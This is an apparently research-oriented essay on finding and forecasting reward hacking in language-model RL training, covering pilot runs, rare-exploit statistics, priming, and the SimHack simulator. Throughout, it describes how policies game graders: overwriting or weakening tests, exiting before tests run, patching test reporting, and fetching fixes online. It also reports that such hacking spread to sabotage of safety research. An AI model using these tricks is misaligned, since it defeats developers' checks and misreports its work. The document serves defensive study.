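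An attack also shows what a grader would accept, which may differ from what a policy does. On DeepSWE, another coding benchmark, Rajan's attacks succeeded on 9 of 112 tasks, but a review of 1,344 passing solutions from five leading models confirmed only 12 as wrong. Both counts are lower bounds. The models also weren't training on the benchmark, so reinforcement learning could produce many more wrong solutions that pass, and only a training run can show whether it does.

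Reviewers also miss things that rollouts expose. Anthropic's April 2026 risk update on its Claude Mythos Preview model reports that checks before training caught many faulty environments, but not all. Zarov and colleagues first found many kinds of flaw by looking at rollouts rather than code.

A reviewer can also read a sample of what the grader receives. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* that even a small sample would probably have exposed a serious error, which let the reward code see the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. Developers try to avoid this because a model rewarded on its reasoning may learn to hide it. Redwood says the error affected 8% of environments, but Anthropic's own figure is about 8% of training episodes.

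Redwood's proposal was to read 100 random examples of the exact input to the grader. If each has an 8% chance of showing the fault, the reader should expect to see it eight times. The chance of seeing it at least once is

1 − 0.92^100 = 99.98%

The calculation assumes that each input is an independent random draw from everything the grader scored. The fault was confined to computer use through a graphical interface, office tasks and a small set of STEM tasks, so the assumption fails if the reader instead takes ten inputs from each of ten environments. Inputs from the same environment will probably all show the fault or all lack it, so the reader has in effect made only ten draws, and the chance of seeing the fault falls to 1 − 0.92^10, or 57%.

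The reader's mistakes may not be independent either. A reader who randomly overlooks the fault half the time still has a 98% chance of catching it at least once. But someone who doesn't know that the grader shouldn't see the reasoning will probably miss the fault in all eight examples, which is why Redwood limited its claim to readers who are told what to look for. Redwood also pointed out that the developer may not have a representative sample to read before the first training run.

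Reading samples is a poor way to catch rare faults. An earlier error at Anthropic exposed the chain of thought in fewer than 0.01% of samples, so reading 100 random samples would have had less than a 1% chance of catching it. A 95% chance would have required reading about 30,000. Redwood suggested focusing some of the reading on influential parts of training, such as the end, where that error was concentrated. It also proposed an automated test that changes only the chain of thought and checks whether the reward changes.

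Reading one input from each environment is more efficient than reading at random for finding faults that affect a whole environment. In a mix of 147 equally common environments, 100 random reads have only a 49% chance of including any particular one, while 147 reads, one from each, cover them all. This method works for a fault visible in every rollout, such as feedback that lists the hidden tests. An exploit that the untrained policy tries once in 1,000 rollouts is too rare to find this way, so the deep pilot is needed, where training can make the exploit common enough to see.

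Once the pilot reveals an exploit, the developer can search every other environment for the same flaw, including those left out of the pilot. The developer should then run another pilot on the repaired environments, because the policy may find another way to get the same answer. In the OpenSWE coding environment, Zarov and colleagues removed the Git history that contained the fixes. In 24 of the 66 sessions in a later audit, the policy fetched the repository or the fix from GitHub instead. The average reward in those sessions was 0.58, compared with 0.05 in the rest.

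## Raising sample counts and exploration in the pilot

A pilot on a few environments has a good chance of catching an exploit that the policy tries once in 1,000 rollouts. If the policy tries it once in 100,000, even a pilot that narrow may have too few rollouts to catch it. The planner can then run more rollouts or change the pilot so that the policy tries exploits more often.

### The arithmetic of rare exploits

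If each rollout contains the exploit with probability p, it lacks the exploit with probability 1 − p. The chance that n independent rollouts all lack it is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of seeing it at least once is

1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose p, the chance that a single rollout produces the exploit, is 1 in 100,000. A pilot of 100 steps with 256 rollouts per step draws 25,600 rollouts and has a 23% chance of producing the exploit. With 1,024 rollouts per step, the chance rises to 64%. A main run of 2.56 million rollouts would produce it about 26 times, even if training never reinforced it.

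Main runs of that size are realistic. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), Xiaomi's report on its latest models, describes training steps of 1,568 tasks with 16 rollouts each, or about 25,000 rollouts per step. One step is nearly as large as the entire smaller pilot, and 102 steps total 2.56 million rollouts.

When a pilot produces no exploits, the planner can use the same formula to find the exploit rate p that would have a 5% chance of going unseen in n rollouts. Setting (1 − p)^n to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 25,600 clean rollouts, the planner can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1 in 8,500, which still allows 300 exploits in the main run.

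| Rollouts in the pilot | Chance of seeing a 1-in-100,000 exploit | Highest rate that zero sightings allow | Exploits that rate would give in 2.56 million rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25,600 | 23% | 1 in 8,500 | 300 |
| 102,400 | 64% | 1 in 34,000 | 75 |
| 300,000 | 95% | 1 in 100,000 | 26 |
| 2,560,000 | over 99.9% | 1 in 850,000 | 3 |

These figures assume that the developer recognises every exploit. If the monitor catches only half of them, the 23% falls to 12% and the 300 rises to 600.

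They also assume that rollouts are independent, but rollouts on the same task aren't quite. Suppose the exploit works on one task in 1,000, and the policy tries it in 1% of rollouts on that task. The average rate is still 1 in 100,000. If the planner reaches 1,024 rollouts per step with 64 new tasks and 16 attempts at each, the chance of seeing the exploit within 100 steps is 61%. With 16 new tasks and 64 attempts at each, it is 53%.

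The assumption most likely to fail is that p stays fixed. The rule of three bounds the exploit rate only for the policy that produced the rollouts, and training keeps changing that policy. If an exploit needs a skill the policy lacks, p is zero until the policy learns that skill, and no number of earlier rollouts will reveal the exploit.

p can change abruptly, as it did for the two small models in *From Rebound to Remedy*. Both could overwrite the function that tested their code, and many of their rollouts did so from the first step. But the replacement tests still checked the code, and the code failed them. Between about steps 10 and 25, the models mostly went back to trying to solve the problems. They then started overwriting the tests again, this time with print statements that could never fail, and this exploit dominated the rest of training. The same sequence occurred with all five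 seeds of each model. A planner who estimated p from successful exploits in the first 20 steps would have badly underestimated its later value.

Even steady growth soon makes the limit useless. Suppose the rate starts at 1 in a million and doubles every 20 steps. The exploit has only a 20% chance of appearing in the 25,600-rollout pilot. By step 140, the rate has passed the limit of 1 in 8,500, and by step 200 it is about 1 in 1,000.

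A planner can reach 102,400 rollouts with 100 steps of 1,024 or 400 steps of 256, and the formula gives the same 64% for both. Larger steps are better if the policy can already carry out the exploit but seldom tries it, because they find it sooner. If the exploit is rare because it needs a new skill, more steps are better.

### Sampling with and without training

The planner can also freeze a checkpoint and draw rollouts from it without updating the model. Because the policy doesn't change during sampling, p is fixed, and the rule of three gives a valid limit for that checkpoint on that mix of tasks. The limit can't show what the model would do after another hundred training steps.

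When the planner raises the sample count during training, the extra rollouts also change the policy. The pilot shows which exploits training can amplify, but it distorts their timing. Deng and colleagues found that exploits emerged earlier with more rollouts per task. If an exploit emerges at step 80 of a pilot with 1,024 rollouts per step, the planner shouldn't forecast the same timing for a main run with 256.

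A planner who needs both kinds of information can train the pilot with the main run's settings, save a few checkpoints, and draw a large frozen sample from each. The extra sampling doesn't change the run's timing, and comparing the checkpoints shows whether p is growing. This still uses a lot of compute, because 300,000 rollouts from one checkpoint is almost twelve times the 25,600 in the pilot itself, though the model doesn't have to train on them.

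### Extrapolating from the riskiest tasks

Sampling from a frozen policy can show which tasks come closest to triggering an exploit, as well as how many exploits occur. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) used such differences between queries to predict failures in a large set of queries from a much smaller one. The paper studied deployed models that users ask for dangerous information, but the method would apply equally to a frozen policy and its training tasks.

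It has four steps:

1. For each query, measure the elicitation probability p, the share of the model's outputs that show the unwanted behaviour.
2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, ln S = aψ + b, where S is the fraction of queries that score above ψ.
4. For a set of n queries, find the score that one query in n should exceed, ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a, and convert it back to a probability.

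The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. For many distributions, the logarithm of S is close to linear in the upper tail.

Suppose the riskiest task in 100 has an exploit probability of 1 in a million, and the riskiest in 1,000 has one of 1 in 10,000. −ln p has then fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. The straight line implies that it falls by another third with every tenfold increase in tasks, to 6.1 for the riskiest task in 10,000 (an exploit probability of 0.2%) and 4.1 for the riskiest in 100,000 (1.7%). A main run with 100,000 tasks would then include at least one on which the policy tries the exploit about once in 60 rollouts, although no task in the sample came near that rate.

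Jones and colleagues used samples of 900 queries to forecast the risk from the riskiest of 90,000. For dangerous information, 86% of these forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across all the sample sizes in this test, 72% were within a factor of ten, and 34% were too low. A simpler method, which fitted a normal distribution to all the scores, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time. A factor of ten is a wide margin for planning, since the true probability in the example above could be anywhere from 0.17% to 17%.

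The method is harder to apply to coding exploits because they can take many forms. In most of their tests, Jones and colleagues calculated the probability of one harmful sentence directly from the model's token probabilities. For exploits, the planner has to sample each task repeatedly and count how often one appears. Jones and colleagues tried this kind of sampling with 100 to 500 outputs for each of 10,000 queries, and correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether the highest probability would pass one half. But if nearly every task has an exploit probability below 1 in 1,000, most counts out of 500 will be zero, and the planner won't have ten scores to fit a line to. Importance sampling, which draws more of the outputs likely to show the behaviour and then corrects for the oversampling, could reduce the number of samples needed.

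The method did worse in later tests. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied it to user prompts marked as toxic and forecast the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that the method assumes the line stays straight far beyond the data and the sample includes the kinds of input that cause the worst failures. A pilot on a subset of environments easily breaks the second assumption. The method also extrapolates only to more tasks for the same model, so it doesn't forecast behaviour at a later stage of training.

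### More rollouts per task

The simplest way to explore more within training is to draw more rollouts for each task. This produces more sightings of an exploit and also makes training more likely to reinforce it. If the policy solves a task honestly 95% of the time and one rollout in a group of 16 uses an exploit, there is a 46% chance that the other fifteen all pass too. In that case, the exploit has zero advantage and training doesn't reinforce it. In a group of 64, that chance falls to 4%. When at least one rollout fails, the exploit's advantage is small but positive.

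*BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) raised the number of rollouts per task from 16 to 512 on a 1.5-billion-parameter model whose progress had stalled after 3,000 steps, and its maths scores started to rise again. The paper's analysis suggests that more rollouts help because rewarding the answers a policy samples can take probability away from correct answers it didn't sample. In the simulations, small groups of rollouts sometimes made correct answers less likely, and very large groups eliminated these losses. "Correct" here means only that the grader rewards the answer, so the analysis also applies to exploits. A pilot with few rollouts per task may therefore lose a rare exploit before it is ever reinforced, and using more rollouts makes this less likely.

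The drawback is the compute required, and *Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone* (2026) calls this approach often impractical at scale. Larger batches use the hardware more efficiently, and Liu and colleagues nearly doubled the number of rollouts they could generate in a given time, but that offsets only a small part of a 32-fold increase.

### Temperature

To pick the next token, a model divides each candidate's score by the temperature and then converts the scores into probabilities, so a higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more likely. If the model has two options and takes the first with probability p at temperature 1, then at temperature T the odds p/(1 − p) become (p/(1 − p))^(1/T). A choice with odds of 1 in 100,000 becomes almost seven times as likely at a temperature of 1.2.

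But an exploit usually needs more than one unlikely choice. After choosing to tamper with a test, the policy has to write code that works, and a higher temperature also makes mistakes more likely. If the exploit then takes ten more choices, each of which the policy gets right 90% of the time at temperature 1 and 86% of the time at 1.2, the overall gain shrinks from sevenfold to about fourfold. With fifty such choices, the exploit becomes slightly rarer than at temperature 1. Raising the temperature should therefore help most with short exploits, such as ending a program before its tests run.

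Experiments on temperature have mostly measured ordinary learning, not exploits. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) found that a temperature of 1.2 kept training more stable than lower settings, both early and late in a long run. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) compared 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 on programming tasks and found that the lower settings led to weaker coding. High temperatures, however, may make the policy's output increasingly random until training breaks down. *SCOPE-RL* (2025) reports that raising the temperature failed to stop the policy from settling on a narrow range of answers.

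The best temperature can also change during training, according to *Exploring Multi-Temperature Strategies for Token- and Rollout-Level Control in RLVR* (2025), which proposes sampling each task at several temperatures at once. In a pilot, the planner can draw half of each group at the main run's temperature and half at a higher one, then check which half produced the first exploits. Both halves train the same policy, so a clean comparison of exploit rates requires sampling from the frozen starting model at both temperatures.

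### Prompts that permit exploits

A planner can also tell the policy that exploits are welcome. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) gives a range of wordings. The most permissive describes the run as partly a test of the environments and asks the policy to exploit them at every opportunity. A milder one says the only goal is to pass the grading script. A neutral one describes the exploits without judging them, and two others forbid them.

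A prompt that asks for exploits separates what a model can do from what it tends to do, without any training. EleutherAI's fine-tuned Qwen and GPT-OSS models differed greatly only when the prompt didn't ask for exploits, so a planner who tested them only with prompts that did would have judged them equally risky.

The prompt also affects how soon exploits emerge in training. Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK AI Security Institute, trained Olmo 3 7B, an open model, six times with prompts that described three exploits. Each run added a different instruction or none. The model learned to exploit in all six runs, soonest when instructed to. Each prompt was run only once, so the order could be partly luck, but the result shows that prohibiting an exploit doesn't keep it out of training once the prompt has described it.

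### Teaching the policy about exploits beforehand

The most effective way to find exploits in a pilot is to give the policy knowledge of specific ones. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). They were studying what happens to a model after it learns to exploit, so they removed most of the search for exploits. They ran reinforcement learning on production coding environments that were open to specific exploits, and told the model about those exploits either in the prompt or by first training it on synthetic documents written to resemble ordinary web text.

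The models learned the exploits and became misaligned well beyond coding. For example, they sabotaged safety research and reasoned about harmful goals. The study is good evidence of what happens after a model learns an exploit, but it can't show how long an unaided policy would take to find one.

Golechha and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2026 with open models and environments. The exploits were returning an object that counts as equal to anything, ending the program before the tests run, and adding a file that changes how the testing software reports results. For the document version, they generated about 70,000 documents and trained each model on them for two passes, totaling about 150 million tokens. They then ran reinforcement learning on competitive programming problems, after removing problems that a strong model could solve in one try.

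| How the policy learned about the exploits | Olmo 3 (7B and 32B) | GPT-OSS (20B and 120B) |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions in the prompt | exploited in most settings | exploited in most settings |
| Documents only, two seeds per model | exploited | did not exploit |
| Documents and descriptions | exploited | exploited |

The documents did teach the models about the exploits. When Golechha and colleagues asked general questions about reward hacking, the models named the specific exploits in 25% to 30% of answers, compared with 0% to 7% before. But before reinforcement learning, the models still almost never used the exploits when the prompt didn't describe them. The documents had raised the number of observed uses from zero to a very small number, which for Olmo was enough for reinforcement learning to amplify.

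It is unclear why GPT-OSS resisted. Golechha and colleagues started from OpenAI's finished GPT-OSS models but used Olmo checkpoints from before post-training, so the difference may reflect earlier training rather than the model family. Priming an early checkpoint could therefore give a very different result from priming a finished model. The policies also learned to exploit faster when the penalty for drifting away from the starting model, another common safeguard, was weaker.

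Golechha and colleagues also only partly reproduced the wider misalignment, finding some extreme examples but no consistent increase across models and tests. In two of the four models, the documents alone raised misalignment before reinforcement learning, which MacDiarmid and colleagues hadn't seen. A pilot primed with documents is therefore a poor way to measure an exploit's side effects unless the planner also tests the model between priming and reinforcement learning.

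The clearest figures on timing come from another replication. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B for 24 steps on 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests, and the prompt hinted at the exploits in every run. When the model had also trained on 56,000 documents that presented exploits as useful to developers, nearly every run was exploiting after 10 to 15 steps. Without the documents, exploits took longer to emerge and did so in fewer runs. Among the runs that learned to exploit, both groups ended with exploit rates close to 100%. Because the tests were wrong, honest solutions earned almost no reward, so exploits would probably emerge more slowly in an environment with correct tests.

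The best evidence for a comparison with unaided training comes from the arithmetic game of Khalifa and colleagues. Six of their eight models never learned to exploit on their own. The researchers then fine-tuned those six on about 15,600 worked examples from a stronger model, 1.2% of which happened to contain exploits. Most of the six then began exploiting within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and two peaked at 80% to 90%. Llama 3.1 8B stayed near zero. A primed pilot in this environment would therefore have predicted heavy exploitation for models that showed none when left alone.

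Khalifa and colleagues also varied the share of priming examples that contained exploits, keeping every dataset at 2,000 examples. Exploitation began earlier at 10% or 20% than at 5%, and in two of three models it also levelled off at a higher rate. The onset and final exploit rate in a primed pilot therefore cannot serve as estimates for the main run, because both depend partly on the share of exploit examples the planner chose.

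### Whether a primed pilot finds the wrong exploits

One objection is that a primed pilot finds exploits that the main run never would. Jones and colleagues warn more generally that a search that optimises for a behaviour can find cases too rare to matter in practice, and can miss real ones if it is directed at the wrong place. A developer who acts on every finding may spend weeks repairing graders that no unprimed policy would have exploited.

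A flaw in the grader is real however the planner found it, and it is hard to show that the exploit would never appear in the main run. Suppose a frozen sample suggests that the unaided policy uses the exploit once in 10 million rollouts. Over a main run of 2.56 million, the chance that it appears is still 23%, even if the policy doesn't get better at it. If the flaw takes an hour to repair, the planner has little reason to work out whether the exploit would have appeared in the main run.

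Before training *MiMo-V2.6*, Xiaomi had an agent attack the environments, starting from exploits seen in early experiments. The agent found many exploits that Xiaomi had not seen in training and that its clean-up had missed. Xiaomi repaired the environments and ran the agent again, repeating this until the agent found nothing. In the final training run, confirmed exploits stayed below 2% of rollouts. This low rate can't be attributed to the repairs alone, because the grader also gave confirmed exploits zero reward and there was no comparison run without the repairs. Xiaomi kept auditing during training because the policy might still find exploits that the agent had missed.

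The objection is much stronger when the planner uses a primed pilot to predict timing or compare recipes. Priming can also steer the policy towards a different exploit from the one it would find unaided. In the arithmetic game, a model that had seen examples learned to overwrite the test, as the examples did, while one that learned unaided changed the target number. These were different models, so priming may not fully explain the difference. But a planner who had seen only the first result might have locked the test file and left the target number editable.

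A prompt that permits exploits without describing any is better for finding unknown flaws, because detailed descriptions mostly lead the policy to exploits that the planner already knows about, and a reviewer can check for those without training a model. Descriptions are more useful for testing whether a repair holds, or whether the monitors detect an exploit once it becomes common. Planners should run either kind of primed pilot separately from the unprimed one, which keeps the main run's prompts, temperature and rollouts per task. Only the onset of exploits in the unprimed pilot can inform the schedule.

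## Forecasting a large run from small reference runs

An unprimed pilot shows when exploits begin under one recipe. A planner choosing between three learning rates and four task orders has twelve recipes to compare, and each needs several seeds. Deng and colleagues built a simulator, SimHack, to avoid most of those runs. They fit it to a few small pilot runs, called reference runs, and use it to forecast when exploits will take over under untested recipes.

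Forecasting an exploit is useful mainly when the developer can't remove it. Deng and colleagues argue that this is often the case, because graders get harder to repair as environments become more complex, and a policy that loses reward whenever a monitor catches an exploit may learn to hide its exploits. A developer who can't close a loophole can still use the forecast to choose the training recipe under which exploits take longest to dominate.

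### How the simulator works

SimHack tracks only the model's behaviour, not its parameters. For each training task, it stores the probabilities that a rollout will be correct, an exploit, or something else (mostly failed attempts). The starting values come from sampling the policy many times on every task before training.

Each simulated training step has four parts:

1. Take the tasks that the recipe schedules for this step, and the number of rollouts for each.
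2. Draw an outcome for each rollout at random, using the task's current probabilities.
3. Compute each outcome's advantage, as GRPO would.
4. Update the probabilities of all tasks, including those outside the batch.

Everything that SimHack learns from the reference runs goes into the fourth part. It works with log-odds, ln(p_exploit / p_other) and ln(p_correct / p_other), and keeps a running total, Δ, of how far training has moved each of them from its starting value. In simplified form, one step changes Δ by

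a × Δ + b

The first term, amplification, scales up or down the change training has already made. The second, spread, represents how rewarding an exploit on one task makes exploits more likely on others. Δ is zero when training begins, so at first only the second term has any effect.

The values of a and b depend on the outcomes just drawn. Each correct or exploiting rollout contributes in proportion to its advantage. Its effect on a given task depends on two sets of fitted numbers, one for how strongly each task influences the others and one for how strongly each task responds. This requires far fewer numbers than fitting a separate one for every pair, which would take almost 4 million with 992 tasks and two behaviours. SimHack also smooths the changes over successive steps and scales them by the recipe's learning rate, so it can simulate learning rates that the reference runs didn't use.

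Deng and colleagues fit the numbers by replaying the reference runs step by step, using the actual outcomes, and adjusting until the predicted probabilities match the observed shares as closely as possible. With these numbers fixed, they simulate each new recipe 100 times. The simulations differ because of random draws, so the result is a range of possible onsets.

In an invented example of one simulated step, the policy currently solves task A honestly in 28% of rollouts and exploits the grader in 2%. Training has already raised the log-odds of the exploit by 1.0 and those of a correct answer by 0.5. The simulator draws 16 rollouts and gets five correct answers, one exploit and ten failures. If correct answers and exploits earn the same reward and all failures earn the same lower one, each of the six passes has an advantage of about +1.3.

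Suppose the fitted numbers turn this batch into the following changes. Task B is not in the batch.

| | a | Δ before | b | Change (a × Δ + b) | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task A, exploit | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 2.0% | 2.6% |
| Task A, correct | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 28% | 30% |
| Task B, exploit | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.10% | 0.12% |

The exploit becomes more common on task B even though the policy hasn't attempted that task in this step. This increase also depended on chance, because the rollouts drawn for task A happened to include an exploit. At a rate of 2%, 16 rollouts contain no exploit 72% of the time, and in those simulations task A would not make exploits more common. A few early draws like this can determine whether exploits take over at step 80 or step 200.

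### The runs behind it

Deng and colleagues trained two models, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B, in 325 runs under 33 recipes. The runs produced over 19.3 million rollouts and took about 9,000 GPU-hours. Of these runs, 305 used Wong and colleagues' LeetCode loophole, which lets the policy write its own test function. The other 20 used the environment that gives full reward for passing only the example tests printed in the prompt.

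The two environments define exploits differently. In the first, a rollout counts as an exploit if its test function is weaker than the real tests, even when the solution is correct. In the second, it counts only if it passes every printed example and none of the hidden tests, so a program that passes the examples and a few hidden tests is classed as "other" even though it earns full reward. SimHack doesn't update on "other" outcomes, so it can't directly represent what the policy learns from these programs.

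### How accurate the forecasts were

For the main test, Deng and colleagues fitted SimHack to ten runs of the 0.6B model, all using one recipe with a random task order. They then forecast runs of the 4B model under eight recipes and compared the forecasts with ten real runs under each recipe.

As a benchmark, they split each recipe's ten runs at random into two groups of five and used one group to predict the other, repeating this 100 times. They scored the simulator against the same held-out groups. Onset is the step at which a run's exploit rate reaches 50%. The table gives the error in the median onset and the loss on a more cautious forecast, the step by which only 20% of runs have reached onset. Lower is better for both.

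| Recipe for the 4B model | Median error, SimHack | Median error, five real runs | Cautious loss, SimHack | Cautious loss, five real runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same random order as the reference runs | 13.8% | 27.9% | 0.156 | 0.105 |
| Another random order | 13.3% | 16.9% | 0.062 | 0.113 |
| Most exploited tasks first | 7.9% | 27.4% | 0.060 | 0.067 |
| Most exploited tasks last | 18.1% | 44.5% | 0.149 | 0.276 |
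| Easiest tasks first | 9.5% | 8.8% | 0.035 | 0.027 |
| 32 rollouts per task instead of 16 | 19.3% | 40.3% | 0.144 | 0.038 |
| 64 rollouts per task | 8.5% | 22.3% | 0.023 | 0.037 |
| Lower learning rate | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 11.3% | 23.5% | 0.079 | 0.083 |

The simulator's median error was less than half that of five real runs. Excluding the lower learning rate, where most runs probably never reached the threshold, raises the two averages to 12.9% and 26.9% but barely changes their ratio.

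A simulation can beat real runs of the recipe it is forecasting because onset varies so much between seeds that the median of five runs is a noisy estimate. This noise affects the benchmark twice, in the five runs that make the prediction and in the five that score it, but it affects the simulator only in the scoring runs. If the noise followed a bell curve, even a perfect forecast of the true median would have an error of about 17% on this test. SimHack's error was 11.3%, so some of its success on these eight recipes was probably luck.

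The recipe in the first row of the table differs from the reference runs only in using the larger model, so it isolates the effect of model size. Its median error of 13.8% is close to the other recipes' errors, so also changing the task order or the number of rollouts added little error. A small model's runs can be informative because SimHack takes the starting probabilities from the 4B model itself and only the way behaviour changes from the 0.6B model.

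SimHack and the real runs scored nearly the same on the cautious forecast. The loss penalises a late forecast four times as heavily as an equally early one. If 20% of runs have reached onset by step 100, a forecast of step 120 gives a loss of 0.16 and a forecast of step 80 gives 0.04. SimHack did worst on the recipe that changed only the model size, where its loss of 0.156 corresponds to a forecast about 19% too late or 78% too early. Its average also depends heavily on the recipe that put the most exploited tasks last. Without that recipe, the real runs would have had the lower average loss, at 0.055 compared with 0.069 for SimHack.

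The cautious forecast is a better basis for scheduling audits than the median, because half of all runs reach onset before the median.

SimHack is better suited to ranking recipes. The rank correlation between its forecast onsets and the real ones was 0.85 (1 would be a perfect ranking), compared with 0.67 for five real runs. With only eight recipes, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4 to nearly 1.

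### What the recipes had in common

SimHack simulates the whole recipe because the starting exploit rate was not enough to rank the recipes. Policies that started with the same rate reached exploit onset at very different times when the task order, learning rate or number of rollouts changed.

More rollouts per task tended to bring onset forward, but Deng and colleagues measured onset in steps. A step with 64 rollouts per task contains four times as many rollouts as a step with 16. If going from 16 to 64 moves onset from step 100 to step 50, the exploit takes over after half as many steps but twice as many rollouts (51,200 instead of 25,600). A planner who compares recipes by compute could therefore reach the opposite conclusion from one who compares them by steps.

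Starting with easy tasks, a common way to speed up learning, also made the exploit appear earlier than many other task orders did. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order leaves the hard tasks for late in training, when few correct rollouts compete with the exploit. That fits the results of Wong and colleagues, whose models exploited the grader more often on hard problems.

Deng and colleagues also used the simulator to choose task orders. They designed several orders by hand to delay exploits, kept the four with the most promising forecasts, and trained the policy on each. On average, onset came 96.6% later with these orders than with four standard ones (random, easiest first, most exploited first and most exploited last). The share of rollouts that solved the task honestly before onset was also 4.7% higher in relative terms.

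Some of that delay may come from the designs rather than the simulator. Deng and colleagues would have had to train on the orders that the simulator rejected as well to separate the two. The average for the standard orders also includes one that deliberately puts the most exploited tasks first. The simulator's forecasts for the eight orders had a rank correlation of 0.79 with the real onsets, which is better evidence for the simulator than the delay.

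The paper's abstract describes the chosen orders as training 96.6% longer "without hacking". This is too strong, because the policy may have been using the exploit for a long time before the exploit rate reaches 50%. A developer who would stop at a 2% exploit rate can't assume that the same orders delay that point by as much.

### What a forecast costs

The ten reference runs took about 133 GPU-hours, and one run of the 4B model took about 49. According to Deng and colleagues, the method's total compute consists of the reference runs, the sampling that supplies the starting probabilities, and a negligible amount for the simulations, which run on CPUs. Counting only the reference runs, SimHack would save GPU time once it replaced three runs of the 4B model.

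But they give no GPU-hours for the initial sampling, in which they drew 1,024 rollouts on each of the 992 tasks, or about 1.02 million. An average 4B run lasted 193 steps, which is about 49,000 rollouts at the default of 256 per step. The initial sampling produced about as many rollouts as 20 of these runs.

Sampling takes less compute than training because the model doesn't have to learn from the results. The saving depends on how much of a training run's compute goes into producing rollouts. The table shows the total for three possible shares.

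| Share of a run's compute that produces rollouts | Initial sampling, GPU-hours | Total with reference runs, GPU-hours | Equivalent in 4B runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 101 | 234 | 5 |
| 25% | 252 | 385 | 8 |
| 50% | 504 | 637 | 13 |

These totals leave out the 0.6B model, but the simulator needs that model's starting probabilities too. Sampling in bulk may be more efficient than sampling during training, which would lower the totals.

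To compare three recipes with one run each, SimHack probably takes more compute than the runs it replaces. For eight recipes with five runs each, the real runs would take about 1,960 GPU-hours, so SimHack takes much less compute even on the last row. After that, each further recipe adds almost no compute as long as it starts from the same model.

A planner could cut the total to about 63,000 rollouts, little more than one training run, by drawing only 64 initial samples per task. But an exploit that occurs in 1% of rollouts on a task would then fail to appear about half the time. SimHack would replace the zero with a small positive number, so the forecast for that task would start from a guess. Even with 1,024 samples, the exploit fails to appear on most tasks where it occurs less than about once in 1,500 rollouts.

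The initial sample can also bound the rate of other exploits that the developer can recognise. If a million rollouts contain no example of one, then by the rule of three its rate before training is below about 3 in a million, with 95% confidence.

### Where the forecasts stop being useful

SimHack forecasts how fast a known exploit will spread, so it can't reveal one that the developer hasn't thought of. Someone has to define the exploit category and supply a detector that can label a million rollouts. Labeling mistakes distort the onset. If the detector catches 60% of exploits, the measured rate reaches 50% only when the true rate is 83%. If it catches fewer than half, the measured rate never reaches 50%.

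SimHack also puts all exploits in a single category. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, small models stopped using one way of overwriting their tests and later took over the grader with another. SimHack would represent this as a single exploit rate that falls and rises again, and it can't represent that only the second method works.

The most serious obstacle to using SimHack on large training mixes is that it fits separate numbers for every task. It has no numbers for a task that never appears in the reference runs, and very unreliable ones for a task that appears only once. In the LeetCode experiments, each task came up about four times per reference run, or roughly 39 times in ten runs. The mix that Zarov and colleagues trained on contains about 2.2 million tasks. Covering each of them 39 times, with 16 tasks per step, would take more than 5 million steps. A developer could fit one set of numbers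 for each environment and share it among that environment's tasks, but the published tests don't measure how accurate that would be.

Forecasting across model sizes has a similar gap. The larger model in these tests was less than seven times the size of the smaller one, came from the same family, and could use the same simple loopholes. If only the larger model can carry out an exploit, the reference runs contain no examples of it spreading for the simulator to learn from. The runs were also short, at about 200 to 400 steps, and trained only a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. It is still unknown whether the approach works for a model with hundreds of billions of parameters trained over thousands of steps.

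Each loophole also needed its own reference runs. To forecast runs in the environment with the visible example tests, Deng and colleagues fitted a new simulator to five 0.6B runs there. Because the fitted numbers describe one loophole on one set of tasks, a planner with 20 known loopholes might need 20 sets of reference runs.

### Measuring what drives a change

SimHack captures the spread of exploits from one task to another but not its causes. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduced Trait Selection Decomposition on 3 December to study those causes. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, developed the framework with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. The framework quantifies the training pressures that make a model's traits more or less common, so researchers can test arguments they have mostly made in words. Apollo Research reports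 that it verified the framework empirically across training pipelines and models. The framework's stated purpose is to find the pressures that favour misaligned traits so developers can intervene at the source.

A paper with a similar aim shows how such a measurement can work and why it may not be a forecast. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, apply the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how the average of a trait changes from one generation to the next. For a trait that is visible in the rollout itself, such as an exploit, the equation is

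change in exploit rate = Cov(ω, s)

Here s is 1 if a rollout contains an exploit and 0 if it doesn't, and ω is the rollout's probability after the training step divided by its probability before. The covariance is positive when the step makes rollouts with exploits more likely on average. If 2% of rollouts contain an exploit and the step makes those rollouts 1.5 times as likely on average, the covariance is 0.02 × 1.5 − 0.02 = 0.01, and the exploit rate rises to 3%.

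Soubki and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, with multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included another person's suggested answer, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. They varied the share of correct suggestions from 10% to 90% and trained for 100 steps with three seeds at each setting. When at least half the suggestions were correct, the trained model followed almost every wrong suggestion in a separate test. The sum of the covariances closely matched the measured change.

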